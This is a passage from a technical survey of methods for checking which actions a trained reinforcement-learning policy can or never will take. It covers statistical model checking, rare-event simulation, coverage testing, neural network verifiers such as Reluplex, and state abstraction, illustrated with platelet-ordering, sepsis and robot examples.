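|---|---|---|
| Platelets: stockout within 200 steps | 0.029 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Platelets: full inventory within 200 steps | 0.0105 | 0 |
| Sepsis: survival | 0.8751 | 0.8751 |
| Bridges: any failure | 0.0355 | 0 |
| Bridges: any in critical condition | 0.1191 | 0 |

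Deleting actions cannot improve the best possible result, because every policy in the smaller model was already available in the larger one. If the trained policy never used the deleted actions, it also remains available. The best stockout probability without the seven unused platelet orders therefore lies between 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, the optimum in the full model, and 0.029, the trained policy's result. The trained policy's probability is about 90 million times the full model's optimum, and the best policy may depend on the orders that the trained policy never places. The study doesn't report the optimum without those orders, although Storm could compute it, since even the full model is small enough.

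For sepsis, the two ends of the range are equal to four decimal places, so any treatment that the trained policy never uses is not needed for survival in that model. Running the deletion test to establish this is unnecessary.

An action is dispensable only with respect to a particular property. If the goal is to avoid full shelves, all 30 nonzero orders are dispensable, because a policy that never orders platelets will never fill the shelves unless they start full. The stockout measure, in turn, does not penalize ordering too much. A deletion test should use a quantity that reflects both risks, such as the model's penalty for missing and expired units.

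The number of actions the auditor deletes at once also matters. If two order sizes are near-duplicates, deleting either alone changes almost nothing, but deleting both could do real damage. The auditor should therefore delete all seven unused sizes together.

A network may also be unable to fully reach the best possible value. With a deadline of 200 steps, the best policy may depend on how many steps remain, but the platelet network doesn't receive that number as an input. This could explain part of the gap between 0.029 and 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, though the study doesn't report a figure for the best memoryless policy.

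### Answering "why didn't it do that?"

A separate line of research starts from a user who expected the policy to do something else. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method in which the user proposes an alternative plan and receives an explanation of why it is impossible or costs more than the agent's plan. In the paper's version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over a skull. If the user suggests walking left instead, the explanation is that this action is possible only when there is no skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull, the explanation is that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the agent's whole plan costs 20.

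To find the missing requirement, the program lists every concept that is absent in the state where the action fails. It then samples states where the action works and crosses off any concept that is absent there too. If nothing is left, the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure. A missing requirement corresponds to an action that is not enabled, and the other kind of answer corresponds to an action that the agent has reason not to prefer. But Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its model. A poorly trained network may reject a better alternative, and then the correct explanation is that the network made a mistake.

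Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, use model checking to answer questions about sequences of tasks, such as why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone. They translate the question into the formula

P>0 [ F (obstacle_I_II & F fire_II) ]

which is true if at least one run contains the two tasks in that order. PRISM checks it on a model whose states record which robot has completed which tasks. If the formula is true, the answer is that the robots can do it. If it is false, the program simulates more runs, starting from the states that came closest to the requested sequence, and checks again. If it is still false, the program compares the states in which the robots completed the failed task with all the others, and turns the difference into a sentence, for example that robot I needs robot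 III's help to rescue the victim.

The extra simulation is needed because Boggess and colleagues build their model from observed runs, not from a written environment. A false formula therefore means only that the sequence did not appear in those runs. They acknowledge this and argue that a sequence still unseen after enough additional runs is infeasible "with high probability", but they don't calculate that probability. Their experiments used 10 additional runs of at most 50 steps each. In COOL-MC's chains, every transition comes from the written model, so a false formula would show that the sequence cannot occur in the chain built from that model.

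The explanations have a related weakness because the program bases them only on what the trained robots do. If the robots always fight the fire before they clear the obstacle, the program will report that the fire "must" come first, even if the environment allows either order. It then mistakes the robots' preference for a sign that the other order is impossible. If the robots never complete a task in any observed run, which is the closest equivalent of an unused action, the program has no successful example to compare with and can report only that the task was not completed in those runs.

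Users found the explanations helpful. In a study with 88 participants, people correctly answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions with them and 0.6 with explanations adapted from Sreedharan and colleagues' method. The questions asked whether a new plan was feasible for the same robots, so the result shows that people could apply the explanations, but not that the explanations identified the true cause. The method took 2 to 127 seconds to answer an infeasible query, with up to nine agents.

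*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to agents that act separately, without a shared clock. The order of two tasks is therefore sometimes unknown, and the program marks conditions that depend on it with "may", as in "Task B may need to be completed". This version works from simulated runs without a model checker.

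Other researchers look for the smallest change to a policy that would produce a better result. According to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), Kobialka and colleagues did this for MDPs in 2025 by computing minimal changes to a strategy that make desirable states likely. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from one observed run with a disappointing reward and finds the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward, even when the transition probabilities are known only within a range. If the smallest change to the platelet policy included a 25-unit order, that would be good evidence that the policy performs worse without it. If the change included only order sizes the policy already uses, the 25-unit order might still be part of another equally small change.

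## What simulation and testing can show

The methods so far need a written model of the environment, and most also need a chain small enough to store. Simulation needs neither. An auditor runs the policy in a simulator as often as time allows and records its actions.

A single run in which the policy takes an action proves that it can take that action in that simulator, but no number of runs without the action can prove that it can't, because a very rare action may also be missing from all of them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) likewise point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures.

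An action seen in a run counts as one the policy takes only if the run began in a state where the real system can start. The log should record both the action the network selected and the action the environment executed, since the two can differ.

### What zero sightings are worth

Suppose a run contains the action with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, that chance is tiny, so a record without sightings is evidence against large values of p. To get a limit with 95% confidence, we find the value of p at which the chance of seeing nothing is exactly 5%:

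(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs, none with the action | Upper limit on its probability per run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 25,000 | 0.012% |
| 6,000,000 | 0.00005% |

The first two rows are typical of robotics. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, uses 10 runs per task and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. A robot that drops its load in a quarter of all runs still has a 5.6% chance of completing 10 runs without dropping it.

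The 95% means that if p were above the limit, a record without sightings would occur less than 5% of the time, not that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

The textbook margin of error is proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the share of the n runs in which the action was observed. It fails when the action is never observed, because q and the margin are then both zero, and even ten runs would seem to prove that the action never happens. Instead of such an approximation, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for estimating how often a policy fails, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. When the action doesn't appear in any run, a two-sided 95% interval of this kind extends up to about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end.

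The calculation also requires independent runs, as *CORE-RL* specifies. A thousand runs of 200 steps count as 1,000 trials, not 200,000, because each step depends on the one before. Repeating a run with the same random seed does not add a trial.

An auditor who checks many actions has more chances to be wrong. To be 95% confident that the limits on all 31 platelet orders hold at once, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error by 31, which raises the limit for each unseen order from 3/n to about 6.4/n.

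### How many runs would reveal the 19-unit order?

If the platelet policy's 19-unit order occurs at a roughly constant rate from the start, its expected wait of about 4 × 10⁸ steps means that each 200-step run has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of including it. An auditor would need about 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁷), or six million, runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test with 25,000 runs, the same as the number of training episodes, would have a 1.2% chance of finding it.

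An auditor using simulation would also struggle to distinguish the 19-unit order from the seven orders that the study reports as never chosen. There is about a 61% chance that the 19-unit order would not appear in a million runs, and the auditor would then have the same evidence about it as about the other seven.

This estimate assumes that the policy places the order at a constant rate. But every run starts from the same stock, and the policy may place the order only after an unusual series of demands that takes weeks to build up. The order would then be rarer in the first 200 steps than in later ones, and six million runs would be too few. One very long run avoids this problem. At a constant rate, it would need about 1.2 billion steps for a 95% chance of including the order, the same total as the six million short runs. If the chain is available, the query P=? [ F<=200 "pr19" ] would replace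 the estimate with a computed value.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate the probability of a formal property, such as "the car eventually crashes". The user chooses an error ε and a small probability δ, and the software simulates enough runs that the estimate is off by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. A formula in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives a sufficient number of runs, which we can rewrite as

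n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 18,400 runs, regardless of how many states the model has.

*On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) applies the idea to neural policies through deep statistical model checking, a method Klauck developed with Timo Gros and three others. During each run, the software queries the network whenever more than one action is available in the model. If the network picks an unavailable action, the run moves to a "stalled" state. This makes unavailable picks visible, whereas COOL-MC's replacement rule can hide them.

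The test environment was Racetrack, a benchmark in which a car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. The network receives 15 numbers describing the car's position, speed and surroundings, and picks one of nine accelerations. In the main experiments, the chosen acceleration failed 20% of the time. Klauck started the car at rest in every cell of three maps and estimated the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal, using the same ε and δ as above.

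On two maps the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but it was above 0.25 on large parts of the third, a ring-shaped track. The cell-by-cell results also showed faults that were not visible in the average training reward. On one map, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised the average reward, but the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in one area near the start. On the ring, a network that always began training episodes at the start line found the lower route to the goal first and never learned to drive the upper part.

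Klauck then made one map's grid progressively finer, until the model had almost 150 million states. The average time per starting cell grew roughly in line with the map's size because the runs became longer, but the number of runs hardly increased, staying between roughly 1,000 and 5,000 for well-trained networks. This is below 18,400 because the software can stop once the results are precise enough, which happens sooner when nearly all runs end the same way. Half-trained networks tended to need the most runs because they sometimes crashed and sometimes reached the goal. The scaling study took 114,129 processing hours, mainly because it covered every starting cell for many networks.

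The study measured crashes and goals, but the same software could estimate the frequency of actions such as hard braking. Its estimates would be far too imprecise for very rare actions. Five thousand runs in which an action never occurs only put an upper limit of 0.06% on its probability, over a thousand times the estimate for the 19-unit platelet order. Estimating that order's probability to within 10% of its value would take about 770 million runs.

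Each network call in Klauck's first experiments took 1 to 4 milliseconds. At that speed, the six million platelet runs, with one ordering decision per day, would take one to four weeks if the calls ran one after another. Building the platelet chain required about 5,200 calls.

### Making rare events more frequent

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that simulation has trouble with rare events, while exact model checking has trouble with large numbers of states. Importance sampling and importance splitting reduce the number of simulation runs that rare events require.

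Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator so that a rare event happens more often, then corrects for the change. Take the one-way chain from earlier, where the policy picks c only in s2, and suppose the probability of moving from s0 to s2 is 10⁻⁷. Ordinary simulation would need about 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing c. If the auditor raises the transition probability to 0.5, about half of all runs contain c. Each of those runs is weighted by the original probability divided by the altered one, 10⁻⁷ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the average over all runs is about 10⁻⁷, the true probability. If a run has several altered transitions, its weight is the product of their ratios.

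The simulator must therefore let the auditor change its probabilities, and must report both the old and new probability of each event. A poor choice of new probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate without any warning. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that the error is hard to bound unless the altered model is perfect, and that finding a perfect one typically means going through all the transitions, which sampling is meant to avoid.

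An auditor who only wants to know whether an action is possible doesn't need the importance weights. Seeing the policy take the action once in the altered simulator proves that it is possible, provided that every transition in that run also has a nonzero probability in the original simulator.

Importance splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and copies runs that get closer to the rare event. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates this with tossing three heads in a row. If the simulator makes seven copies of a run after the first head, each copy that reaches three heads counts as 1/7 of an occurrence. If it then makes five copies of one of those runs after a second head, each of the five that reaches three heads counts as 1/35.

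In one variant, called Fixed Effort, the simulator starts a set number of runs at each stage from the states that earlier runs reached. Suppose an action requires six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. Its probability is 10⁻⁶, so ordinary simulation needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of producing the action at least once. With Fixed Effort and 1,000 short runs per stage, about 100 runs from each stage reach the next, so 6,000 short runs are enough to estimate all six probabilities. Multiplying them gives an estimate of the action's probability.

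Splitting requires a simulator that can save its complete state and restart from it with fresh random numbers. If the policy has memory, the saved state must include it. The auditor also needs an importance function, which should give each state a higher number the more likely the event is to follow. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) states that efficiency depends heavily on the levels at which the simulator splits runs.

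Low stock is an obvious importance function for a stockout, but there is no obvious one for a 19-unit order, because nobody knows in advance which stock levels make the network pick that size. One could copy runs as the gap narrows between the network's score for 19 units and its highest score. But the gap may be wide in one state and vanish in the next, so this might not help. Splitting also can't help when an action depends on a single one-in-a-million event, because there is no intermediate stage at which to copy the run.

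Neither technique can prove that an action is impossible. If no run gets past the fourth stage, the fifth may be unreachable, or the auditor may have chosen the stages badly.

### Testing the states that matter most

With a written model, an auditor can combine testing and model checking. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) query a policy only in the states where its decision has the greatest effect on safety. Their program starts with no information about the policy's choices. For each state, it computes the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have. It then ranks the states by how much the choice of action changes the highest achievable probability, and queries the policy in the top few. It deletes the actions the policy did not pick in those states and recomputes both probabilities.

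As the program queries the policy in more states, the two numbers move closer together. If the lower one reaches the required safety level, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in the states not yet queried. If the upper one is below that level, the policy is unsafe from that state.

Pranger and colleagues needed 33 queries to classify all 196 states of a small grid with lava and slippery tiles, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Querying in random order took almost 196 queries. They then tested drone policies in a model with 25,517 states and different wind strengths. Although these policies were designed for safety, the two for the strongest winds behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was possible. In one drone comparison, ranking the states cut the total time from 1,793 seconds to 270.

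For an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the program grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. If none of the tested states failed, it marked the whole group as safe. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but removed the guarantee, since an untested state could still be unsafe.

The method can prove a policy safe without revealing which actions it uses. In the lava grid, 163 states remained unqueried, and the policy could have picked any action in them. The ranking would be of little use if an auditor replaced the safety property with "never takes action a". In any state where the policy could either take a immediately or still avoid it forever, the choice changes the achievable probability from 0 to 1, so all these states tie for first. The auditor would have to query the network in nearly every state where a is enabled and that the policy might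 reach, which is close to building the chain.

### Coverage measures

Software testers often report coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests executed. Several measures for reinforcement learning follow the same idea, and some count actions.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a set of coverage measures that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. One divides the range of actions into sections and calculates the share that the tests reach. Another divides the number of distinct state-action pairs in the tests by the number of all possible pairs. The survey also covers neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, which Trujillo and colleagues adapted to reinforcement learning in 2020. Neuron coverage is weak evidence of which actions a policy takes, because the policy's network can activate every neuron without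 ever picking a 25-unit order.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "action coverage" differently, for actions that the tester forces. The method looks for boundary states, from which a wrong move inevitably leads to an unsafe state. It then goes back k steps from each one and creates a test for every combination of k actions. With 31 order sizes and k = 2, that would be 961 tests per boundary state. Full coverage in this sense doesn't show that the policy would choose any of these combinations itself.

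When a measure counts the policy's own actions, a score of 100% may be impossible. The platelet policy uses only 24 of its 31 order sizes, so no test from the normal starting state can score above about 77%. A tester who gets 77% can't tell from that number whether the other seven order sizes are unreachable or the tests were too few.

The maximum coverage of state-action pairs is even lower. A deterministic policy takes one action per state, so if the measure counts every state separately, a complete test of the sepsis policy, which has 25 treatments to choose from, would cover only 4% of the pairs. Counting only the pairs that the policy can reach would raise the maximum to 100%, but a list of those pairs would already show which actions the policy never takes.

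Shi and colleagues take their ranges from the states and actions that occurred during training. This keeps the measure practical, but during training an agent tries many actions that the finished policy never takes, and these still count as missing.

Coverage is more useful for guiding the search. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the software makes small changes to test inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach something new. For the platelet policy, it could vary the sequence of daily demands and keep any sequence that leads to a new stock level or order size. Any order found this way is reachable if the model allows those demands. If the software instead changed the stock levels directly, it might find an order in a state that the policy never reaches.

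### When simulation is the better choice

Many environments have a simulator but no written model. Ordinary simulation needs only a program that accepts an action and returns the next situation, but the implementation of deep statistical model checking described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) requires a formal, executable model.

Simulation also works when there are too many states to list, or infinitely many, as with a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. It handles one run at a time, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states, as Klauck notes. To build a finite chain for such a robot, a modeller would have to merge nearby states, often through over-approximation, which can add behaviour the real system lacks.

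The platelet simulator, for instance, could draw demand from the full Poisson distribution instead of capping it at 20 units. Six million runs of 100 days would then include about 8,000 Wednesdays with demand above 20. In this case, exact analysis could also drop the cap. Stock never exceeds 30 units, so every demand of 30 or more empties the shelves, and a modeller could merge all such demands into one outcome without changing the policy's behaviour.

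Simulation also works for policies with a memory, which COOL-MC cannot handle directly, because the simulator can carry the memory from step to step. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that statistical model checking does not depend on the memoryless property. The zero-sightings limit still holds if each run starts with the memory reset. If the deployed policy keeps its memory for months, the runs must also last for months, because an action that depends on a long history will not appear in short runs.

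## Proofs about the neural network itself

A neural network verifier treats the network as a formula and proves a claim about every input in a region at once, even when the region contains infinitely many inputs. Simulation and exact chain construction, by contrast, query the network one state at a time. The verifier also does not need a chain or a model of the environment.

### The robot and the obstacle

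Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose network receives laser distance readings and information about the robot's goal. The network gives each of three actions a score: y₀ for driving forward, y₁ for turning left and y₂ for turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must not drive forward, even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong.

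The region is a box of inputs centred on the readings for that obstacle. Each reading may differ from its central value by up to the largest expected sensor error. The network never picks "forward" in this box if no input in it satisfies both

y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂.

Using ≥ instead of > also rules out ties, which the policy might break by choosing "forward". One of the platelet policy's 31 order sizes would need 30 inequalities, one for each of the other sizes.

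### Searching for a counterexample

One kind of verifier searches the region for an input that satisfies all the inequalities. Any such input is a counterexample to the claim that the policy never takes the action there. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the claim.

The hidden neurons make this search difficult. Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative value with 0 and leaves other values unchanged. If we knew which neurons had negative values, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard method for linear inequalities could complete the search. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of negative and non-negative values.

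*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids trying most combinations of negative and non-negative neuron inputs. The solver lets some neurons break the ReLU rule at first, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into a negative and a non-negative case for a neuron only after that neuron has needed five repairs.

The test networks were prototypes for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs and picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Two of the claims were that a network never picks "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved both claims for all 42 networks it checked. The 84 proofs took about 11 hours in total and averaged about 900 splits each, compared with 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of active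 and inactive ReLUs.

Reluplex did not prove every claim about missing actions. It ran out of time on the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. It disproved a claim that a network would advise only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in a certain region, by finding an input for which the network gives different advice. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

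### Why the exact problem is NP-hard

The same paper proves that the exact problem is NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly for every network would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can make every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "p or q or not r". The network receives 1 for a true variable and 0 for a false one. For a clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a ReLU helps to compute

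y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if all three are false. Now let action a's score be the sum of these results over n clauses, and let action b always score n − 0.5. The network picks a exactly when every clause is true, so proving that it never picks a means proving that the clauses cannot all be true together. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 would break this argument, so the full proof adds ReLUs and constraints that force each input close to 0 or 1.

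Trained networks can be much easier than this worst case, as the average of 900 splits shows, but nothing guarantees it.

### Bounding the scores

Bound propagation computes ranges instead of searching. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works layer by layer, computing a range for each neuron and finally for each action's score. A single pass is fast, but the ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

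Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, action a scores x, and action b scores x + 0.5. Action b always scores 0.5 higher, so the network never picks a. But the separate ranges of the scores, [0, 1] for a and [0.5, 1.5] for b, overlap, so they don't rule out a score of 0.9 for a and 0.6 for b, although no single x produces both.

Bounding the difference between the scores solves the problem, because

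(x + 0.5) − x = 0.5

for every x. The verifier has to cancel x before it computes any ranges. If it subtracts the finished ranges instead, it gets [0.5 − 1, 1.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 1.5], which still allows a to win.

Splitting the range of x into three also completes the proof, even with separate ranges:

| x | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.5 to 0.83 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.83 to 1.17 |
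| 2/3 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | 1.17 to 1.5 |

In every row, a's highest score is below b's lowest. Splitting the interval for x into only two parts is not enough, because for x between 0 and 0.5, a's scores range up to 0.5 and b's range down to 0.5, which does not rule out a tie.

A real network has ReLUs between the input and the scores, so terms no longer cancel exactly. Many verifiers therefore bound each ReLU with straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the interval at z = 0 removes this error, because the ReLU is linear on each side.

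Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Cutting each of the sepsis policy's 47 inputs into three would give 3⁴⁷ ≈ 2.7 × 10²² boxes, so verifiers split only the boxes that are still undecided. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on trained policies and found that bound-propagation tools outperformed exact solvers as the number of claims grew.

### The condition for "never"

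Let R be the set of outputs that the bounds allow. It contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the region, and usually some that it cannot. Let Y be the set of outputs that make the network pick the action. If R and Y do not overlap, the network never picks the action in that region. If R lies entirely inside Y, the network picks the action for every input in the region. If R lies only partly inside Y, the verifier must tighten its bounds or split the region.

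In this setting, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as R lying entirely inside the unsafe set. That test would catch a robot that drives forward for every input in the region but miss one that drives forward for half of them. A proof that the policy never takes an action requires that R and Y do not overlap.

### What a region proof leaves out

A region proof covers the network's choice at a single moment. It doesn't establish whether the policy ever reaches the region or what it does elsewhere. If the robot always turns away before it gets close to an obstacle, a proof about obstacles directly ahead is correct but has no practical effect. A robot that never drives forward into an obstacle could still hit one while turning.

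To prove that an action is unused, the auditor would ideally choose a region that contains every input the environment can produce. Suppose a verifier proved that the platelet network never picks 25 units on any day, for any stock up to 30 units. That order would then be unused whatever the demand, even above the model's cap of 20 units a day. This result would be stronger than finding no such label in the chain. But the claim may be false, since the network could pick 25 units at a stock level that the blood bank never reaches.

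A counterexample is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses the action. It could be a state that no transition leads to, like state 4 in the extended toy MDP. If the verifier treats inputs as real numbers, it could even be a state that cannot exist, such as a shelf holding 3.7 units.

Some tools map the inputs for which a network picks a given action, and an auditor could compare this map with the states the policy reaches. On a collision-avoidance benchmark in the same survey, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate tool PREMAP covered 90.8% of the area in 12.8 seconds. If a method can miss part of the area, an empty map does not prove that the network never picks the action.

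### Merging states and the direction of error

To find out whether the policy reaches a region, the auditor has to include the environment in the analysis. Exact chain construction does this when the states are few enough to list. Abstraction merges many real states into one abstract state and treats anything possible in one of them as possible whenever a run enters the abstract state. The result is an over-approximation, which includes every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur.

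The one-way chain from earlier shows the effect. The policy would pick d in s4, but no transition leads there, so it never takes d. If s1 and s4 are merged into one abstract state, a run enters that state from s0 with probability 0.9, and the abstraction allows the policy to pick either b or d there. The abstraction therefore gives d a probability of up to 0.9, although the true probability is 0. Separating s1 from s4 again removes the error.

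The abstraction cannot miss an action that the policy takes in the model, because every real run has a matching run in the abstraction. So if the abstraction never reaches an action, the policy never takes it in that model. An action that the abstraction does reach may still be impossible.

### Cells, boxes and octagons

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, combine region proofs with model checking. (Sydney Katz led this study, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They divide the input space into cells and use a verifier to list the actions A(c) that the network could pick somewhere in cell c. An upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell then follows from

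P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′),

where T gives the probabilities of moving to other cells. The maximum assumes the worst listed action throughout the cell, even if the network picks it only in one corner. The method also assumes the worst next cell for each outcome. Smaller cells reduce both errors.

The program starts with one cell that covers the whole input space and splits any cell with more than one possible action, down to a minimum size. To save time, it first queries the network at a cell's corners and, if the actions differ, splits the cell without calling the verifier. For collision-avoidance networks with four inputs and nine advisories, this took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to images.

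If an action is in none of the cells' lists, the network never picks it anywhere in the input space. If it is in some cells' lists, the auditor can make those cells the target and compute the upper bound from the starting cell. A bound of zero would prove that the policy never takes the action in the modelled environment.

A year earlier, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker built abstractions outwards from the starting states instead of dividing up the whole space. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, represents abstract states as boxes. For each action, it adds a final layer to the network whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it doesn't. It then bounds this output and splits the box until each piece is too small to split or the network either always or never picks the action there.

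MOSAIC was tested on two balancing tasks, a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a cart with four. Each action had a 20% chance of executing twice by mistake. MOSAIC could analyze seven steps ahead, which took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum's abstraction grew to about 225,000 states after refinement. MOSAIC proved a failure probability of zero for part of the starting region, but only for those seven steps. Such a proof cannot establish that the policy never takes an action after that.

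In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose actions probabilistically. The probability of an action can vary within an abstract state, so each transition has a range of probabilities. To find the range, the program solves two optimisation problems per action, one for its highest score and one for its lowest. Combining an action's highest score with the other actions' lowest scores gives an upper limit on its probability. Gross and Spieker point out that their exact chains need no such encoding of the network.

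If the network in the worked example used a softmax, it would pick a with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38 for every x. The separate score ranges only show that this probability is between 0.18 and 0.62. Splitting the range of x into three narrows this to between 0.30 and 0.46. The program likewise splits abstract states until the probability ranges are narrower than a chosen threshold. If the upper limit on an action's probability is small in every abstract state, an auditor can use the largest of these limits as ε in the earlier bound H · ε.

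One of their benchmarks shows how misleading an over-approximation can be. A policy has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps by choosing when to hit it. The table gives results for the larger of two starting regions. Octagons, unlike rectangles, can have diagonal edges. The optional shortcut merges a new abstract state into an earlier one that contains it.

| Shape | Shortcut | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
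|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Octagons | no | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |

The octagons prove that this policy cannot fail within 20 steps, but one of the rectangular abstractions gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure probability. An auditor who saw only that bound might reject a policy that is safe over those 20 steps. On the other two benchmarks, the program could analyze only seven steps for a car following another and six for a pendulum within its three-hour limit. The upper bound on the car's failure probability ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the settings.

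### Policy predicate abstraction

Policy predicate abstraction has no such time horizon. It takes a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the stock is at most 5 units", and groups all states that satisfy the same ones into one abstract state. The program adds a transition from one abstract state to another if a solver finds a real state in the first from which the policy's action leads to a real state in the second. Each solver query includes the whole network, with its ReLUs.

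*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* reports that the original 2022 version worked better than an abstraction that ignored the policy. Users had to supply the predicates for that version, but a 2023 version finds them automatically. It starts with a single predicate that separates unsafe states from all others, and looks for an abstract path from the start to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program checks whether real states can follow that path under the policy. If they can't, it adds predicates to separate states it should not have merged, as with s1 and s4, and tries again.

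These versions treated every chance outcome as possible and ignored its probability. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) added probabilities, so the program can check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a given limit. A counterexample is then a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. The paths must all be possible from the same real starting state, so two paths with probability 0.3 each count as 0.6 only if some starting state allows both. The program also tries different limits to find lower and upper bounds on the true probability.

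The benchmarks are planning tasks with random mishaps. In Blocksworld, blocks can fall, and the policy fails if too many end up on the table. In Puzzle, tiles can slide into forbidden positions. In Transport, a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The networks have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the program finished 16 of the 32 test cases. In five of the others, it narrowed the probability to a range less than 0.3 wide.

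| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Range for the probability of failure | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25–0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17–0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27–0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95–1 | 31,376 |
| Transport | 32 | 0.1–1 | unfinished |

Of the two networks for 4 blocks, the one with layers twice as wide took 229 times as long. Network size affects the time far more here than in exact chain construction.

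Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Storm solved one test case, in 180 seconds, and the others solved none. Their own program needed less than 80 seconds for that case. But the model checkers had to compute the network neuron by neuron as part of the model. COOL-MC, which avoids this, was not in the comparison, so the results don't show how exact chain construction would perform on these tasks.

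None of these tasks involves a search for unused actions, but the method could support one. The auditor would add the monitoring variable q, hidden from the network, and define q=1 as unsafe. "Never" means a probability limit of zero, so the auditor only needs to check whether any path reaches q=1, and the version without probabilities should be enough. The probabilistic version would be useful for an action that is possible but rare.

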